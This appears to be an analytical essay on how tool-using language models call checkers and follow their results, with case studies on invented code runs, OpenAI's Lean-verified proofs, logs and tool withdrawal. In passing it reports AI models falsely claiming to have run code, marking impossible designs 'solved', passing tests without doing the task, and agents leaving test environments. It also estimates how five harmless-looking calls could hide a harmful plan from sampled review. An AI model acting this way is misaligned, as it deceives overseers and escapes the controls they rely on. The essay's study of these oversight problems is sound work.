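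If the goal is to limit a model by withholding its checker, the size of the improvement matters more than its source. Taking Python away from TRICE-30B would lower its score by 9.1 points on average, but would still leave it 5.7 points above the model the researchers started with.

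## Whether trained models consult the checker and follow it

With Python available, TRICE-30B still got about 18% of its test questions wrong. Python could not have prevented all of these errors. But a model can also fail despite having a good tool, either because it never runs the check or because it runs the check and keeps its own answer.

### How many wrong answers get out

Suppose a model drafts an answer that is right with probability p. When the draft is wrong, the model calls the checker with probability c, its call rate, and then acts on the result with probability h, its follow rate. If the checker is perfect, a wrong draft becomes a right answer with probability ch. The share of wrong answers that the model releases is therefore

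(1 − p)(1 − ch)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's drafts are right 80% of the time (p = 0.8), it checks 90% of them (c = 0.9), and it follows the checker's result 95% of the time (h = 0.95). Out of 1,000 drafts, 200 are wrong. The model releases 20 of these without a check. It checks the other 180 but ignores the result on nine, so 29 wrong answers go out, or 2.9% of all drafts. A gate would release none, because the software checks every answer whether or not the model calls the checker.

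An error rate of 2.9% is tolerable for a single question, but an agent may need many right answers in a row. If it needs fifty and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 77%. With both rates at 99%, the model's error rate would fall to 0.4%, and the chance of at least one error in fifty answers would fall to 18%.

Both rates cover only wrong drafts, whereas a published call rate usually covers all questions. Suppose the model in the example calls the checker on every right draft but only half of the wrong ones. Its overall call rate is still 90%, but c is 0.5 and 10.5% of its answers are wrong. This could easily happen, since a model may not check a wrong answer it is confident in.

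The formula also makes assumptions that don't always hold. It assumes that the checker's result is always correct and always answers the user's question, that checking never turns a correct draft into a wrong answer, and that the model's drafts are equally good whether or not a checker is available.

Ma and colleagues break down the benefit of their zoom tool in a similar way, but also subtract the cases where a call turns a right answer wrong. Suppose the model in the example calls its checker on half of its right drafts, and 5% of those become wrong. Its rate of released wrong answers would then rise by 2 percentage points, to 4.9%.

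### Calls that models don't make

A model that already reasons well may rarely use a tool it is offered. Before the TRICE training, the two Qwen3 thinking models scored lower on BeyondAIME when the prompt offered Python, even though they almost never called it.

| Model | Accuracy without Python (%) | Accuracy with Python offered (%) | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.3 | 50.3 | 0.07 |
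| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.0 | 58.0 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 51.3 | 39.5 | 1.38 |

For the two thinking models, c is practically zero, so by the formula they should release as many wrong answers as they would without Python. They released more, so offering the tool made their drafts worse. Further attempts didn't make up for it. Qwen3-30B-Thinking solved 79% of the problems at least once in four attempts without Python, and 68% when Python was available.

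The instruct model lost almost 12 points, the most of the three models in the table, even though it called Python more than once per problem, so calling the tool more often is evidently not enough to prevent the drop. The table therefore doesn't support the claim in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* that this sharp drop is a weakness of thinking models that ordinary instruct models don't share.

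*When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) found a related effect in six models. Giving them access to a tool they didn't need suppressed their answers to varying degrees. In some models this went together with calling the tool, but the two behaviours were distinct. Adding an earlier tool call to the conversation helped the most affected models and hurt the least affected.

Training with rewards for correct answers doesn't necessarily fix the call rate either. Of 370 questions that Ma and colleagues' Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong after such training, with zoom available, it had called the tool on only 99. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 of the other 271 and judged that the model should have zoomed on 82. If the rest were similar, about 60% of the 370 failures involved a missed call. The call rate on all wrong drafts would be higher than 99 in 370, because the 370 exclude questions where zooming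 corrected the draft.

Models also make many calls that cannot help. *R²* (Zhao, Wang and Yang, 2026) compared repeated attempts with and without visual tools on seven sets of questions about images. Tools clearly helped on at most 12.44% of the questions in any set. Yet Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 1.13 calls per question after ordinary reinforcement learning with tools.

Zhao and colleagues then penalized the model for calls whose results made little difference to the text it wrote next, and for any call on questions it could reliably answer alone. Compared with ordinary training, this cut calls by 12% and left average accuracy about the same, but accuracy rose by almost 14 points on the questions where tools had been doing harm. Models that average one call per question can therefore have very different values of c.

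### Results that don't change the answer

If a model acts on what a tool returns, a false result should change its answers. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to six open models that can zoom into images. Whenever a model asked for part of an image, the software instead returned a random piece of the same shape from that image. The table shows the results on V*, a test of finding small details in photographs.

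| Model | Accuracy without zoom (%) | With zoom (%) | With random pieces (%) | Attempts that ran out of calls, random pieces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 59.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 84.8 |

The content of the returned image hardly mattered for DeepEyes and Thyme, which did about as well with random pieces as with the real ones on this test and the other four. The last three models did look at the image. They often wrote in their reasoning that it didn't match the request, then asked again until they had no calls left. When Wang and colleagues forced an answer at that point, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below normal. False results could therefore harm mainly the models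 that used their tool's results.

A result that changes nothing is sometimes harmless because the model already strongly favored the right answer. Wang and colleagues measured how far the right option led the most probable wrong one in the model's probabilities before each call. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the lead was above 95 points before 64% of calls. Zooming in could add little on those calls, and they have no bearing on h, which concerns wrong drafts. On the remaining calls, the real image increased the lead by 55 points more than a random piece did. For DeepEyes, the difference was only 10 points, so it gained little from looking even when it was unsure.

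Wang and colleagues suspect that rewarding only the final answer causes these habits, since a rollout that calls the tool and ignores the result gets the same reward as one that uses it. They have not tested this by changing the reward. Their experiment also covers only zooming, which gives the model another view to interpret, whereas a program that prints the right number leaves much less to interpret.

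### Models that overrule a correct program

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied open models trained to reason with Python. In one case, the question asks for the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The model reasoned its way to 18, which is the squared distance to the points where the curve crosses the horizontal axis. Its program returned the correct answer, 17, but the model still answered 18.

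Xu and colleagues had a language model search more than 32,000 cases for conflicts between a model's reasoning and a program's output. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers contained such a conflict, and in over half of the conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. Some of those programs were also wrong, so the cases where the program was right and the model ignored it are more telling. These made up at least 15% of the errors for each of four models on each of four sets of problems.

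That figure makes the follow rate look worse than it is. In the invented example, the model followed the checker 95% of the time, but the nine results it ignored caused 31% of the 29 wrong answers it released. To find h, the auditors would also have to count the wrong drafts that the program corrected, because those never appear among the errors.

Xu and colleagues provide better evidence that following the checker matters, because they raised accuracy without any further training. Their software computes the model's confidence in each program from the probabilities of the program's tokens. If the confidence is high enough, the software adds an instruction to accept the result. Otherwise, it tells the model to use the result to reconsider its reasoning and code. Average accuracy on five sets of mathematical problems rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points in the eight models they tested. ToRL's 7-billion-weight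 model went from 54.8% to 60.0%, and ReTool's 32-billion-weight model from 61.7% to 69.2%. They chose the confidence threshold by experiment and report its effect on the same five sets, so tuning may account for some of the gain.

A model can also follow a checker too readily, so a high follow rate is useful only to the extent that the checker's results are correct. *Tools Fail* (2024) gave models a broken calculator that returned altered answers. The models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it, even when they could have relied on their own answer.

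### Stating the problem and reporting success

The models in these audits are small by the standards of late 2026. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, tested twelve newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on a similar question. The researchers asked for engineering quantities, such as the bending moment left in a steel beam after a load is removed, and told the models to mark each reply "solved" or "cannot solve". Half of the designs were impossible because the stated load would make the beam collapse or the stated speed would make a spinning disk burst. Separate questions asked for the collapse load or burst speed itself. The table gives the results for six models.

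| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Possible beams solved (of 20) | Limits calculated precisely enough (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 19 | 9 |

The bottom three models could calculate the limit to within a tiny fraction of a percent, yet they accepted beams loaded 10% or 30% beyond it. In one reply, Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the collapse load, but still gave a bending moment and marked the problem "solved". Across the beams and disks, the three models accepted 74 impossible designs and gave an answer for each. Of these replies, 27, all from the two Opus models, either stated the violation or included a limit below the requested value.

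Part of this could be due to ambiguity in the problem. The original wording didn't specify which of two beam sections sets the strength at one support, and under the more generous reading, all but six of the impossible beams become possible. But when Yang and Wang spelled out the rule, Opus 5 still rejected only 4 of the 20, and in 13 of its 16 acceptances it stated that the load was too high.

The results depended on what the models were asked. When asked only whether the load or speed was feasible, Opus 5 rejected all forty new impossible designs and none of the possible ones. It accepted some of those impossible designs when asked for a full answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the same pattern on beams. These models were doing their own checking, so the experiment did not test how they would treat an outside checker. It does show that a correct result in the model's own text may have no effect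 on the status that other software reads. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had perfect scores, so not all current models fail this way.

### Calls that never ran

Call rates estimated from transcripts may also include calls that the model made up. The research group Transluce reported in April 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 had generated false claims of having run code. The 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model trained to imitate only rollouts with Python did much the same.

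Suppose the model in the earlier example appears to call its checker on 90% of its wrong drafts but invents a third of those calls. It then really calls the checker on only 60% of them, and the share of wrong answers released is 8.6% instead of 2.9%. The invented results do further harm if they make the model more confident in a wrong draft.

A log can also show a very high number of real calls, most of which computed nothing. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, a model at an early stage of imitation training had to find how many parts ten planes divide space into. After some sensible calls, it tried to use an optimization program and got an error that the tool was unknown. It imported the software package again, repeated the identical call and got the same error, and continued like this for more than eighty calls. It then listed combinations of planes until it reached the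 token limit.

### The necklace problem

A model can call a working checker, follow the result and still be wrong. One BeyondAIME problem is to count the different necklaces of 16 red and blue beads in which no three neighbouring beads are the same colour. Two necklaces count as the same if turning or flipping one gives the other. The answer is 88.

Counting every arrangement separately would give far too many, since most necklaces appear up to 32 times, once for each way of turning or flipping the ring. By a standard result called Burnside's lemma, the number of different necklaces is the average, over the 32 movements, of how many arrangements look the same after each movement.

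Before the TRICE training, Qwen3-30B-Thinking applied the lemma in text and got 2,420 / 32 = 75.625, which had to be wrong because the number of necklaces must be a whole number. The model then made its only call to Python, as a final check, but it had written its own assumptions into the program. One line set the total for the sixteen flips to sixteen times a single number, as if every flip left the same number of arrangements unchanged. The program also rounded the division down, which removed the fraction, and the model answered 75.

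TRICE-30B used the same lemma but had Python count each part:

1. The first program tried every pattern on rings of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 beads. It found 2,206 valid arrangements of the full ring, and from these counts the model worked out a total of 2,272 for the sixteen rotations.
2. The second program counted the flips. Eight of them have an axis that passes through two beads, and each leaves 42 arrangements unchanged. The other eight have an axis that passes between beads, and each leaves 26. The total is 8 × 42 + 8 × 26 = 544.
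3. The model calculated (2,272 + 544) / 32 = 88.
4. Two more programs listed all 2,206 arrangements and sorted them into groups that turning or flipping makes identical. There were 88 groups.

The last step doesn't use the lemma, so it could have exposed a mistake in how the model applied the lemma. The first model's check could not do that, because it repeated the assumptions it was supposed to test.

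Python ran both models' programs correctly. The first model consulted its checker and followed the result, so its failure counts against neither c nor h. The formula needs another factor, q, for the probability that the check tests what the user wanted to know:

(1 − p)(1 − chq)

Mohsenvand's small model, which handed its sums to an exact procedure, wrote the right computation for 92.8% of word problems. Setting q to 92.8% raises the share of wrong answers in the invented example from 2.9% to 4.1%.

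The same factor limits a gate. If the software takes both numbers in a multiplication directly from the user's request, q is 1 and the gate releases no wrong products. But the gate can pass a wrong answer if the model writes the program or formal statement that the gate runs. With q at 92.8%, up to 1.4% of the answers in the example would be wrong even though the software had checked them all. Models also sometimes pass a test without doing the task it is meant to check, and a gate that relies on such a test will release those answers too.

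## What an outside checker allows other people to do

If a gate releases a wrong answer, people outside the company can still catch it, provided they have something to test. A model that calls a checker and one that has absorbed it can score the same but differ in what outsiders can test, how much outsiders can reconstruct afterwards, and how easily an operator can repair or remove an ability. Calling an outside tool can also add risk, because it can let a model do more than it could before.

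### Running the check again

When TRICE-30B answered the necklace problem with 88, its solution included four short programs that anyone can run again without access to the model. A model that had learned to do Python's calculations itself might write only "88", and a sceptical reader would have to solve the problem from scratch to check it.

However, outsiders can re-check an answer even if the model never called a tool. A complete Lean proof that a model wrote without running Lean would give them just as much to test. The answer has to be published in a form that a program can check. Training with tools helps because it produces programs and formal proofs along the way.

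OpenAI gave outsiders a lot to check on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and 216 don't. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results could have problems. In August it had published a much smaller set, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and all ten results came with Lean proofs, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

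To re-check a formalized result, an outsider downloads the files and runs Lean on them. They check that the proof assumes no extra axioms and has no gaps, which people can mark in Lean with the word "sorry". The last step, the only one that needs a mathematician, is to read the final statement and see whether it matches the claim in the manuscript.

Someone has to check the unformalized results in full. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three came from a cluster without Lean proofs. This is consistent with Lean keeping such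 mistakes out, since its kernel rejects a step with the wrong sign. But all three withdrawals came from a single mistake, so they are weak evidence of how common errors are in manuscripts with or without Lean proofs.

Accounts differ on who found it. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Infobae's article dates from late November and still gives the share of formalized results as 42%. It quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that lack a Lean proof.

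The manuscripts are slow to read. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found that seven were relevant and only one had a Lean proof. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. The same writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release and got a reply that described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination". Neither reaction shows that a result is false. A Lean proof could establish that a theorem holds even if nobody could follow the paper.

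Checking the Lean version would not establish that the written proof is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations for fluid motion with the Lean version. One lemma in the written proof controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean files uses m + 5, which is a weaker claim with a slightly different proof. For another estimate, the Lean files contain a different bound, proved by a different argument.

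Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorized the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 this gives −1 instead of 1. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. This confirmed the user's theorem but not the user's proof. Revising until Lean accepts favors replacing a faulty argument with a different one.

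Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks that the Lean code captures a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Outsiders therefore have good grounds to believe the theorem, but they still have to referee the paper as usual.

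Outsiders can run these checks only if they have the files. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee released the material about a month later, and until then nobody outside could run any check. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical blog post, observes that the committee's assessment of the central claim mainly tests whether the Lean code agrees with the prose. It also disputes that the result solves half of the prize problem. Lean can't settle that dispute because it is about what the theorem means.

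### What a log contains and what it leaves out

The software that runs a tool call can log the exact program, reply and time. If the model has no access to this log, comparing it with the transcript will reveal invented calls. For example, if the transcript shows ten runs of Python and the log has six, the model made up four. The log can also show where a computation went wrong, such as the line in the first necklace program that treated all sixteen flips alike.

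A log doesn't show why the model wrote that program, which other approaches it dropped, or how it planned to use the result. An agent that requests the list of accounts on a server leaves the same log entry whether it is repairing the login page or looking for a way to break in.

The model's written reasoning might fill that gap, but it is a much weaker record, because it can describe program runs that never happened or reach a conclusion that the final answer contradicts. In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. This is the company's own assessment, but it is more believable because OpenAI had little to gain from saying so.

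With OpenAI's mathematical releases, it is also easier to check a result than to find out how the model reached it. OpenAI published a model's "narration of its thinking process" with each of the ten August results, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The narration is itself text from a model, and nobody can run it as they can a Lean proof. For the October release, OpenAI gave abridged summaries of the reasoning for 10 of the 372 families. It didn't release the prompts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland would treat that claim as unverified until other people can run the model.

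A dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof depends on this missing information. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. The Lean files can't help settle the matter because they contain the steps of the argument but not its origin. Complete logs of the agents' tool calls might help, since they would list the documents the agents opened, though not anything the model had learned in training.

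### Repair and withdrawal

Suppose an operator finds that its calculator multiplies in 64 bits and so gets the ten-digit product wrong. Once the operator replaces that one program, every model that calls it gets the right product. If the operator kept a log of calls, it can also rerun them to find out which users received wrong products.

If a model has learned the same mistake, its developer has to prepare new examples, train the model again, and test whether the correction extends to numbers outside those examples and whether anything else got worse. The developer also has no list of past multiplications to recheck. Copies of the old weights on other people's computers keep the mistake, but so do old copies of a calculator.

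Some abilities in the weights are easier to repair than others. Sah added the arithmetic circuits to the network directly, so Sah knows which numbers to change or delete. Training doesn't provide that information. Repair is hard more because nobody knows which weights produce an ability than because the ability is in the weights.

An operator can also limit a tool, for example by capping the number of calls or allowing only some kinds of program. It can also switch the tool off, which takes effect at once. How much ability the model then loses depends on how much of it training put in the weights. Without Python, TRICE-30B lost about three fifths of its gain from training, and without its tools the *SpatialCLI* model lost about a third.

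These shares don't settle whether withdrawing the tool makes a system safe, because that depends on the success rate at which a harmful task becomes practical. Suppose that rate is 75%, and a model's scores on the task match TRICE-30B's average scores in mathematics. Switching off the tool would lower the model's success rate from 81.9% to 72.8%, just below the threshold. If the threshold were 70%, the operator would lose a useful tool and the task would still be practical. An operator that relies on withdrawal in an emergency therefore needs to measure the model without its tools beforehand. It also needs to be the one running the model, since anyone with a copy of the weights can connect another interpreter.

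### An interpreter does more than check

A developer may have added a code interpreter to prevent mistakes in arithmetic, but depending on how the operator has set it up, the model's programs may also be able to change files, send messages or contact other computers.

An absorbed checker doesn't carry this risk, so on this point it is safer than an outside one. Percepta's network can execute a C program inside its weights, but it only outputs text. If the program tried to delete a file, the file would remain unless outside software read the text and carried out the instruction.

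Voss (2026) reports in *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* that Google testified to the New York City Council in October 2026 that its agents had left their test environments three times and reached the live internet.

Developers who need only exact arithmetic can avoid most of the risk by offering a calculator instead of an interpreter. They would lose much of the benefit, though, because a calculator can't run the searches that helped TRICE-30B. So the tools that add most to a model's ability also tend to need the most careful isolation. A tool's replies also carry some risk, because the model reads them as part of its text, and somebody who tampers with the tool can mislead every model that relies on it.

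### One proof or a million calls

The Navier–Stokes result is the best argument that an outside checker makes a large difference. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 agents worked on the problem. No outsider could read everything they wrote, and if the reasoning of such models is becoming harder to monitor, reading it would help less each year. With a Lean proof, outsiders can instead run the final files through Lean and study one statement, however confused or misleading the work behind the proof was. If the agents had learned to do Lean's checking themselves and reported that the proof was correct, outsiders would have only the assurances of 10,000 copies of the same model, which could all share the same mistake.

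Most work that people give to agents doesn't end in a theorem, and for that work the advantages of an outside checker may shrink as the number of calls grows. If 10,000 agents each made 100 calls, and a person needed thirty seconds to read each call, reading them all would take about 8,300 hours, or some four years of full-time work. A reviewer could read a random 1% of them, but if a harmful plan consisted of five calls that each looked innocent, the chance of seeing even two of the five would be about one in a thousand. The operator would probably hand the log to another language model. The log would still be exact, but a network's weights would again determine how it was interpreted.

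Withdrawing a tool would similarly become less effective as agents gain more tools. Taking away an agent's only tool prevents it from doing some tasks, but an agent with thousands can often replace a missing calculator with a spreadsheet, a database or a program it writes itself. To block those tasks, an operator would have to find and remove every substitute.

When few of an agent's calls matter, a person can more easily review them before the software carries them out. If only 12 of 5,000 calls can change anything outside the agent's sandbox, a person can review those 12 in six minutes. This works as long as the sandbox contains the other 4,988.
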